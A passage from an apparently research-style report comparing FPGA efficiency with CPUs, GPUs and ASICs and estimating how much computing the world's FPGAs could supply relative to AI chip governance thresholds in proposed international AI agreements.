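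The same trick explains how an FPGA can sometimes match a custom chip. In DeHon's survey of filters, FPGA versions with constant weights needed 0.7 to 1.9 times the area-time of custom chips whose weights could change. A custom chip with constant weights was 15 to 30 times better than the FPGAs. The FPGAs therefore matched the more flexible custom chips by solving an easier problem, which is useful if the owner can load a new circuit whenever the weights change. The chips in these comparisons came from different process generations, and DeHon adjusted their areas for this but not their speeds.

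### Where a processor's energy goes

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) simulated a chip with four simple processors compressing high-definition video. The chip used about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC for the same job, and it would have needed 500 times the area to match the ASIC's speed.

Each instruction used about 140 picojoules. The operations are mostly additions and comparisons of 8- to 16-bit numbers, which need only a few tenths of a picojoule each. Most of the remaining energy goes to fetching and decoding the instruction, reading registers and the data cache, and driving the clock and the registers between pipeline stages.

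Eliminating instruction fetching, which is often blamed for this waste, would improve energy efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating all energy use outside the arithmetic units would improve it by a factor of 20. The remaining gap exists because the arithmetic units are more general than the task requires.

Hameed and colleagues then customized the processors in two steps. First they added vector instructions, let each processor start two or three operations at once, and merged common sequences of operations into single instructions. These changes improved energy efficiency by a factor of 10 and performance per area by a factor of 14. The chip still used 50 times the energy of the ASIC, because about 90% of the energy used by an instruction that does ten or more tiny operations still goes to overhead.

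The second step was to build special circuits into the processors. One searches for the best match between two blocks of video. It compares 256 pairs of pixels in a single cycle, and its registers can shift a whole image block by one pixel in any direction, so it rarely has to fetch the data from memory again. With several such circuits, the chip matched the ASIC's speed and came within a factor of three of its energy use.

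This study did not include an FPGA, but Kuon and Rose's ratios allow a rough estimate of how one would compare, since both sets of figures are for 90 nm. An FPGA circuit uses 7 to 14 times the switching energy of an ASIC and needs 54 to 119 times the silicon for the same throughput. It would therefore use 36 to 70 times less energy and 4 to 9 times less silicon than the simple processors. Compared with the processors with vector instructions, it would use only 4 to 7 times less energy but need 1.5 to 3.3 times more silicon. These estimates leave out leakage, which would reduce the FPGA's energy advantage. They suggest that an FPGA can save energy on such work even when it does less per square millimeter than a good CPU.

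Video compression is close to the best case for custom circuits. Hameed and colleagues chose it partly because the gap was known to be large. They note that a floating-point operation uses about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video compression, so in floating-point work overhead is a smaller share of the total and custom hardware saves less.

### GPUs, and the limit set by memory

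A GPU also spreads the overhead of an instruction over many operations, so it is harder to beat than a CPU. *Single-chip heterogeneous computing* (Chung, Milder and colleagues, 2010) compares CPUs, GPUs, an FPGA and ASICs on matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and option pricing. CMU's lecture *Heterogeneous Parallelism and Hardware Specialization* (2019) gives rounded figures from this work. An ASIC matched a CPU core's performance with about a thousandth of the area and a hundredth of the power, while GPU cores did 5 to 7 times as much work per unit of area as CPU cores. The chips date from around 2010, and CPUs and GPUs have changed a great deal since.

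The lecture doesn't give a matching figure for the FPGA. As a rule of thumb, it puts GPUs at about 10 times the energy efficiency of a CPU and ASICs at 100 to 1,000 times. For FPGAs and programmable signal processors, it suggests about 100 times, followed by three question marks. That seems high for an FPGA, since dividing the ASIC range by Kuon and Rose's power ratio of 14 gives 7 to 71 times the CPU's efficiency. A GPU could therefore be more or less efficient than an FPGA, depending on the task.

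Chung and colleagues also found that the benefits of all these chips can shrink when memory bandwidth is scarce. One reason is that reading from memory can take far more energy than arithmetic. According to the CMU lecture, a floating-point operation takes about 20 picojoules, while reading 64 bits from a phone's main memory takes about 1,200. If a program does one operation on each number it reads, and the processor adds 140 picojoules of overhead, the total is 1,360 picojoules per number. A circuit without that overhead would use only about 10% less energy.

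### Equal-performance ratios in 2026

*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability*, the 2026 paper cited earlier for its ratio of 4 for neural networks, also compares FPGAs with GPUs and CPUs. It estimates carbon footprints and takes its area and power ratios from six older works. The ASIC ratios come from Tan's 2021 thesis. The GPU ratios come from Nurvitadhi and colleagues (2019) on recurrent neural networks and Giasemis and colleagues (2025) on reconstructing particle tracks for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The CPU ratios come from Thomas and colleagues (2009) on random numbers, He and colleagues (2024) on the language model Llama 2, and Arucu and Iliev (2025) on signal filters.

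Each ratio is the FPGA's area or power divided by the other chip's at equal performance:

| Task | Other chip | Area ratio | Power ratio | Source of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | ASIC | 4 | 3 | Tan |
| Image processing | ASIC | 7.4 | 1.25 | Tan |
| Cryptography | ASIC | 1 | 1 | Tan |
| Recurrent networks, built for speed | GPU | 4.4 | 1.02 | Nurvitadhi and colleagues |
| Recurrent networks, built to save energy | GPU | 3.2 | 4.2 | Nurvitadhi and colleagues |
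| Particle tracks | GPU | 0.38 | 0.49 | Giasemis and colleagues |
| Random numbers | CPU | 2.8 | 0.005 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | CPU | 0.78 | 0.086 | He and colleagues |
| Signal filter | CPU | 2.4 | 0.011 | Arucu and Iliev |

It is believable that the FPGA used less power than the CPU, because an FPGA can use far less power on regular arithmetic even if it needs more silicon. The two most extreme power ratios are harder to believe. For random numbers, the FPGA would have 2.8 times the CPU's area and use 1/200 of the power, or 1/560 as much power per square millimeter. Yet the same paper lists 220 watts for a 550-square-millimeter Agilex 7 and 125 watts for a 257-square-millimeter Core i9, which is 0.40 and 0.49 watts per square millimeter. A circuit can run below its chip's maximum power, but a factor of 560 suggests that the area and power figures don't describe the same hardware.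 The signal filter has the same problem, with a factor of about 216.

The GPU ratios depend on how much of each chip the task used. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* counts only the used share of the hardware as area. The particle-track result is the most favorable to FPGAs, and according to the paper, GPUs are typically underused on such work. The result is good evidence about that experiment, but a task that makes heavy use of a GPU could easily show the opposite, as the recurrent networks did.

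Cryptography is the oddest row in the table, because a ratio of 1 means that FPGAs lose nothing by being programmable. Kuon and Rose's soft-logic circuits took up 17 to 54 times the area of the ASIC versions, before any allowance for speed. The paper again argues that ASICs carry circuits for many possible uses, but that doesn't apply to an ASIC that runs one fixed cipher.

How an FPGA's carbon footprint compares with other chips' depends on how many applications it is reused for. For one neural-network application, the FPGA's estimated footprint is 164% higher than the ASIC's. For five applications it is 46% lower, because in the model every new application needs a new ASIC. GPUs need replacing less often. In one comparison, the FPGA's footprint falls below that of GPUs after 5 applications if each GPU can serve two of them, but only after 11 if each can serve five.

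All the chips in the model use a 10 nm process, but the ratios come from measurements on several generations of hardware. The random-number comparison is from 2009, when CPUs had much narrower vector units. The ratios are therefore useful for testing what a carbon estimate depends on, but not suitable for converting a stock of FPGAs into an equivalent number of CPUs or GPUs.

### Work that suits a circuit

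FPGAs do best on tasks with many independent operations, because doing these in parallel makes up for the FPGA's slow clock. In one genome-sequencing comparison from the 2000s, an FPGA at 125 MHz was 100 times as fast as a 2.2 GHz Opteron, so it did about 1,760 times as much work per clock cycle. A numerical simulation from the same period ran only about 6 times as fast on an FPGA as on a Pentium 4.

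Small numbers also favor FPGAs. A letter of DNA needs only two bits, and an FPGA can use two wires for it. A processor has to pack many letters into a wide word to avoid wasting most of its arithmetic unit.

FPGAs do better when a task repeats the same steps for a long time, as in a key search or a video filter, because every part of the circuit then has work at every clock tick. The best tasks also stream their data, so each number enters once and the circuit rarely has to read it from memory again.

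### Work that doesn't

FPGAs are badly suited to programs with many branches. The circuit has to contain both sides of every branch but needs only one at a time, so much of the silicon sits idle. Often each step also needs the result of the one before. DeHon gives an example in which ten 8-bit operations have to happen in order before the next round can start. Ten separate operators are no faster than one operator used ten times, so the FPGA takes about ten times as much area as a small processor that does the job equally fast.

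The last stage of video compression is an example. It packs the results into as few bits as possible, one symbol after another. Vector instructions and the other general improvements made it only 1.1 times as fast. Hameed and colleagues made it 17 times as fast with special circuits, but they had to change the algorithm first. Energy use fell by a factor of only 8, compared with 60 to 350 for the parallel stages.

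Programs that jump around a large memory gain little from an FPGA because the memory is slow. If each read gives the address of the next one, an FPGA with a memory delay of 85 nanoseconds can follow about 12 million links per second, no matter how good its circuit is. A CPU has a shorter delay and much larger caches. An FPGA can do better when many addresses are available in advance and it can request them all at once.

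Unlike a key search, an operating system has a huge amount of code, most of which rarely runs. A program with a million 32-bit instructions takes up 4 megabytes as software. If each instruction became its own 32-bit circuit, with one lookup table per bit, the program would need 32 million tables, about as many as 27 VU9P FPGAs contain. An operating system therefore still needs a processor.

Many real programs combine both kinds of work. DeHon cites the rule that 10% of a program's code often takes 90% of its running time, and recommends turning that part into a circuit while a processor runs the rest. If the circuit is 30 times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

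1 / (0.1 + 0.9/30) ≈ 7.7.

Even an infinitely fast circuit could not get past a factor of 10.

### The cost of designing the circuit

None of these ratios includes the designer's time. A programmer can move most software to a new CPU by recompiling it, but for an FPGA, a designer has to decide what to run in parallel, which number formats to use and how to organize memory. High-level synthesis, which translates a program in a language such as C into a circuit, automates part of this work. Andy He and colleagues used it for Llama 2. The programmer usually still has to reorganize the code, because a program written for a CPU keeps its data in one large memory and runs its steps in sequence.

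*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* assumes that each FPGA application takes 0.5 to 2.5 months to write, 0.5 to 1.5 months to compile and 0.1 to 1.5 months to test, or 1.1 to 5.5 months in total. On those assumptions, a CPU would finish a three-week job before most of these designs were ready, so a published speedup can be a poor guide to what an owner would get in practice.

AI coding tools could change the engineering work FPGAs require more than they could change the silicon ratios, but the evidence so far is thin. Langhammer and colleagues used Claude Code to edit programs for their small processor, not to design the circuit. Scores on short circuit-writing exercises would not be enough either, because much of the work lies in making a large design fit, reach its clock speed and give correct results on real hardware. A convincing test would compare engineers with and without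 the tools on the same programs, measuring the hours they spent and the speed of the finished circuits. Until someone does this at scale, it is safer to assume that efficient FPGA versions exist mainly for tasks that are valuable enough, or run for long enough, to justify months of work.

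## How much computing the world's FPGAs could supply

The world has few large FPGAs compared with its AI chips. A rough middle estimate is that their usable AI computing equals that of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or 0.02% of the world's total. (The H100 is a data center GPU from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of AI computing.) The true figure could be dozens of times lower or higher, because FPGA makers' public figures don't separate large chips from small ones. Still, a single large FPGA is enough for some small jobs.

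### What governance proposals cover

Proposals for controlling AI through its hardware pay little attention to FPGAs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify international AI agreements, covers only AI accelerators and leaves CPUs and consumer GPUs to further research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, asks in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) whether someone could repurpose computing hardware that isn't specific to AI, but leaves the question open. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods considers most CPUs and non-data-center GPUs too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects that states will have to adjust this later.

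*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take 7.3 days to do 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the amount of training that would require approval, and two years to do 10<sup>24</sup>, the amount above which the draft prohibits training.

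The draft's definition of AI chips lists GPUs and several kinds of AI accelerator, but not FPGAs. It may also include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster above the threshold whose chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". A large enough FPGA cluster would therefore seem to need monitoring, though the draft leaves the precise definition to an annex.

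A much lower threshold would be hard to enforce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s. To check how people use a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had secretly collected a hundred gaming GPUs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains the closest parallel to the treatment of FPGAs. It proposes AI chips with built-in, tamper-resistant controls. Because many chips without these controls would remain in use, it also proposes registering the ones that matter for AI and inspecting data centers for unregistered clusters. Governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs, since there are too few to build a very large cluster and anyone buying a large share of them would attract attention. Whether governments could also exempt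 FPGAs depends on how many there are and how much computing each can do.

All of this assumes controls that mostly don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed to verify a treaty, such as on-chip metering, are also the least mature.

### How many FPGAs match a processor, an accelerator or a cluster

For general-purpose work, the target is AMD's EPYC 9965, which equals at least 100 Haswell cores. The largest Stratix 10, full of Wong's out-of-order soft processors, equals about 1.36 of those cores, so matching the EPYC takes

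100 / 1.36 ≈ 74 FPGAs.

A VU9P FPGA full of small GRVI processors equals about 16 Haswell cores, so seven of these FPGAs are enough for programs that can be split into thousands of small pieces.

AI chips need a different measure because they work at different precisions. Scher and colleagues use total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export controls also use. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

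989 × 16 = 15,824.

On 8-bit numbers, the same TPP means 15,824 / 8 = 1,978 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Sixteen H100s therefore have a peak of about 31,650 TOPS. AMD's Versal VC1902, with its AI engines, has a peak of 135, so matching the cluster takes

31,650 / 135 ≈ 235 FPGAs.

The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using the B200, with 4,500 TOPS, as an example of a recent AI accelerator. The EPYC's peak on 8-bit arithmetic is about 111 TOPS, assuming each core starts two vector instructions per cycle and each instruction does 64 multiply-accumulates. For soft processors, the AI columns count each of the VU9P's 420 billion instructions per second as one useful operation. A real program would also need instructions to load numbers and count loop iterations, so it would take several times as many FPGAs.

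| How the FPGA does the work | One EPYC 9965 | One B200 | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size soft processors (Stratix 10) | 74 | – | – |
| Small soft processors (VU9P) | 7 | 10,700 | 75,400 |
| DSP blocks (Alveo U55C) | 5 | 174 | 1,218 |
| AI engines (VC1902) | 1 | 34 | 235 |

The first column combines two kinds of work. The soft processors match the EPYC on ordinary programs, while the DSP blocks and AI engines match it only on 8-bit arithmetic. One VC1902 can multiply matrices about as fast as the whole EPYC, but its AI engines can't run an operating system.

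The FPGAs compare even worse on power and price. FPGA makers negotiate prices with large customers, so the costs below assume $5,000 per board, which is low for chips of this size. The H100 power figure of about 670 watts each comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports that 15 million H100-equivalents consume over 10 gigawatts.

| To match 16 H100s | Power (kW) | Cost |
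|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 11 | $0.5 million |
| 235 VC1902s | 39 | $1.2 million |
| 1,218 U55Cs | 183 | $6.1 million |
| 75,400 VU9Ps with soft processors | 3,000 | $377 million |

The VC1902 boards would be cheaper than the H100s only if they cost less than about $2,100 each. For general-purpose work, seven VU9P boards would cost $35,000 and 74 Stratix 10 boards $370,000, while the EPYC 9965 launched at about $15,000.

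The figure of 235 is for whole-number arithmetic, which is usually enough to run a neural network. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, and the VC1902 peaks at only 8 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second. Matching the 16 H100s' 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second would take nearly 2,000 chips. Someone could train with lower-precision arithmetic instead, but would need methods that work at that precision.

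An FPGA cluster could also exceed the draft treaty's memory limit long before its computing limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a U55C has 16. If the treaty counts FPGA memory in the same way, 81 U55Cs would exceed the limit with only about as much peak arithmetic as one H100. The memory limit is therefore much stricter for FPGAs than for the GPUs Scher and colleagues had in mind.

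### How many large FPGAs there are

FPGAs are common, but most are small. AMD's *From Invention to AI Acceleration* says that AMD and Xilinx have shipped more than 3 billion FPGAs and related chips in 40 years. AMD estimates that as many as two thirds of them, or about 2 billion, are still in use, according to eeNews Europe's *AMD celebrates 40 years of Xilinx*.

This number is a poor measure of computing power, partly because of the chips' age. AMD made its Spartan II chips for about 25 years, so equipment with very old designs is still in service. Makers also sell far more small chips than large ones. Lattice, which specializes in small and mid-range FPGAs, shipped over 150 million units in a year, according to Quartr's *Lattice Semiconductor (LSCC) 28th Annual Needham Growth Conference Virtual summary* (2026). Its sales are about $500 million, or just over $3 per chip, according to Quartr's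 *Lattice Semiconductor (LSCC) 53rd Annual JPMorgan Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference* (2026). A single large FPGA can therefore cost as much as a thousand of Lattice's.

Revenue is a better guide to the number of large chips. Lattice values the whole FPGA market at $7.5 billion a year, while Fortune Business Insights' *Field Programmable Gate Array Market* puts it at $13.9 billion for 2025. These sources may be counting different products. AMD's revenue doesn't resolve the difference, because its embedded division also sells ordinary processors and custom chips (AMD, 2025).

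Altera's sales show how misleading one year can be. Its revenue fell from about $2.9 billion in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2024, partly because customers were using up chips they already had, according to TechTime's *Altera’s Growth Signals a Recovery in the FPGA Market*. Altera's chief executive has since reported growth of over 20% in 2025 and expects about 25% in 2026, as 中财网's *AI机器人需求爆发 Altera年增长重回20%* (2026) relates. Its 2026 revenue would then be about

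$1.5 billion × 1.2 × 1.25 ≈ $2.3 billion.

Less data is available on the remaining makers. MarketsandMarkets' *FPGA Manufacturers* estimates that AMD, Altera, Lattice, Microchip and Achronix together have 80 to 86% of the market. All other makers, including the Chinese ones, therefore have at most a fifth, so even doubling their sales would change the total much less than other uncertainties do.

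The split between large and small chips is the weakest part of the data. Scotts International, a market-research vendor, gives high-end chips 65.8% of the market in 2025. Fortune Business Insights gives mid-range chips 52.4% in 2026, which leaves less than 48% for high-end ones. The two vendors probably draw the line between the categories in different places, and neither defines them by how much computing a chip can do.

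Altera's prospectus may soon provide better data on what the company sells. Altera filed confidentially to go public in 2026, according to KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO*.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The computing that FPGAs could supply is

devices in use × share large enough × throughput per device × achievable utilization.

Since nobody seems to publish the share of large devices, the estimate gets the first two terms from revenue. In the middle case, half of a $7.5 billion market goes to large FPGAs at an average price of $3,000, and the chips stay in use for eight years:

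$3.75 billion / $3,000 × 8 = 10 million large FPGAs.

This equals about 0.5% of the 2 billion AMD chips still in use, which seems plausible. The average price is lower than the $5,000 per board because it covers only the chip and because big customers get discounts.

The estimates of throughput per device start from the U55C card's 26 TOPS. That card has one of the largest FPGAs of its generation, so the middle case uses a lower average of 20 TOPS. The high case uses 40 TOPS, which would require about one large FPGA in eight to have AI engines or tensor blocks.

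Utilization depends on the share of boards available for computing, which is limited because most FPGAs are already in use in other equipment. It also depends on the share of peak speed that a program reaches. Athur and colleagues reached less than 35% of peak speed with AMD's ready-made software, while Taka's tuned designs reached about 50% to 60%.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
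| Yearly spending on large FPGAs | $1.5 billion | $3.75 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Average price | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Years of sales still in use | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Large FPGAs in use | 1.8 million | 10 million | 61 million |
| Peak per FPGA (8-bit TOPS) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of boards usable | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of peak achieved | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 190 | 10,000 | 740,000 |

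The last row assumes that H100s also reach half their peak, or 989 TOPS each. For the middle case,

10 million × 20 × 0.10 × 0.50 / 989 ≈ 10,000.

The prices, the years in use and the share of usable boards are assumptions. The high case is especially generous because it combines the largest market estimate with the largest share for high-end chips and a low price. Its inputs are unlikely to all be right at once.

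The share of usable boards adds the most uncertainty to the estimate, since it differs by a factor of 17 between the low and high cases. Spending on large FPGAs differs by a factor of 6, throughput by 4 and price by 3.3. A survey of what people use large FPGAs for would improve the estimate more than better performance measurements.

Newer chips won't change these figures for some time. Altera says its upcoming Agilex 27 will have up to four times the logic capacity of its earlier high-end chips, according to TECH+'s *FPGAのロジック容量を最大4倍に、Alteraが次世代「Agilex 2X」の技術詳細を説明* (2026). But ServerNews' *Altera представила семейство FPGA Agilex 2X* (2026) reports that Altera plans to deliver engineering samples only from the second half of 2027.

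### Compared with the world's AI chips

*AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. From AMD, it includes only Instinct accelerators, so the total excludes FPGAs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation.

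That stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If that rate held, the stock reached about 60 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026, or between 50 and 73 million using the summary's range of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth factor.

The middle estimate for FPGAs is 0.02% of the world's AI computing, and the high estimate is 1.2%. Even if every large FPGA in the high case were available and ran at full speed, the total would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 2% of the world's AI computing. At the current growth rate, the world adds about 200,000 H100-equivalents per day, which would match the middle estimate in just over an hour and the high estimate in about four days.

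### Compared with the world's servers

FPGAs could supply a larger share of general-purpose computing than of AI computing. If the average large FPGA holds half as many soft processors as the Stratix 10 and VU9P in the earlier examples, it would equal about 0.7 Haswell cores with full-size processors or 8 with small ones. The 1 million usable boards in the middle case would then match 7,000 to 80,000 EPYC 9965s, and the roughly 30 million in the high case would match 210,000 to 2.4 million.

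For a rough comparison, if the world has 50 million server processors in use and the average one is a quarter as fast as an EPYC 9965, their total capacity equals that of 12.5 million EPYCs. FPGAs would then add 0.06 to 0.6% to that capacity in the middle case and 2 to 19% in the high case.

The upper ends of both ranges require programs that can be split into thousands of tiny pieces, and few server programs can. With full-size soft processors, which can run ordinary software, FPGAs would add less than 2% even in the high case.

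### Memory, links, boards and electricity

Counting chips overstates how useful FPGAs are, because it leaves out their limited memory and bandwidth. A cluster of 235 VC1902s would have the arithmetic of 16 H100s, but at 102 gigabytes per second each, its total memory bandwidth would be 24 terabytes per second, compared with about 54 for the H100s. The FPGA cluster would therefore generate text for one user less than half as fast at best. Many other FPGAs are on boards with little external memory, since a radio or a network switch may not need much.

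Dividing work among more chips also means more communication. In training, chips that work on different examples have to combine their updates to the model's weights. For a model with 8 billion weights and 16-bit updates, that is 16 gigabytes per step. Sending it once over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty counts separate machines as one cluster, takes

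16 × 8 / 25 ≈ 5 seconds.

Training takes many thousands of steps, so slow links between chips could leave them idle most of the time. FPGAs have fast transceivers, and many were built into network equipment for that reason. But a finished board's connectors suit its original use, so reaching the chip's full link speed may require a new board.

Other boards are unsuitable because they either accept only encrypted configurations from their manufacturer or control machines that people can't switch off. Data center cards and boards once bought for cryptocurrency mining are much easier to reuse. If these make up only a few percent of large FPGAs, the low case's 3% is a better estimate than the middle case's 10%.

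Ownership of FPGAs is scattered too. AMD sold its FPGAs to more than 7,000 customers, whereas five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The 1 million usable boards in the middle case would therefore be spread over thousands of organizations, and none could use more than a small part of them without buying from the others.

Electricity would become a problem at scale. If each board uses 100 watts, the middle case needs 100 megawatts to match 10,000 H100s, which would use about 7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from their power use. A data center of that capacity built from VC1902s would need about 147,000 chips and use 24 megawatts, so it should be easier to find than one with H100s.

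### Large projects and small jobs

The numbers support the view that FPGAs are a negligible source of computing for large AI projects, and suggest that other gaps in verification would matter more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a small fraction of the world's AI computing could fall within verification's margin of error. If a census of AI chips missed 1% of 60 million H100-equivalents, the missing chips would do about 60 times as much work as all the usable FPGAs in the middle case.

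The number of FPGAs in the world would not limit small computing jobs, although the cost and the months of design work might. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a single U55C ran a language model with 8 billion weights. A cluster of 1,218 U55Cs, which would match the draft treaty's threshold on peak arithmetic, is only 0.1% of the large FPGAs sold in a year in the middle case.

It is less clear what a cluster of this size could accomplish. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 235 VC1902s could do 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with that much computing harmless so far, but warn that better algorithms could change this. The same cluster would need two years for 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 34 years with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Training at the prohibited scale within three months would take about 1,900 chips with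 8-bit arithmetic, or 32,000 with 32-bit floating point.

FPGAs would also be an unlikely choice as long as gaming GPUs were uncontrolled. Matching 16 H100s would take about 49 gaming GPUs, compared with 235 VC1902s or 1,218 U55Cs, according to figures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Gaming GPUs also run existing AI software. If governments exempted gaming GPUs, exempting FPGAs would add little risk, but if they controlled gaming GPUs too, FPGAs would become a more important gap.

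The strongest reason to take FPGAs seriously is that they can do ordinary computing. Even if every CPU had built-in controls, a single FPGA with a soft processor could run Linux, encrypt messages or control a machine. These jobs need little electricity, and a mid-range FPGA is large enough for many of them. The number of suitable chips is therefore probably much higher than the estimated 10 million large FPGAs, which makes that estimate a poor guide to how many people could do such work.
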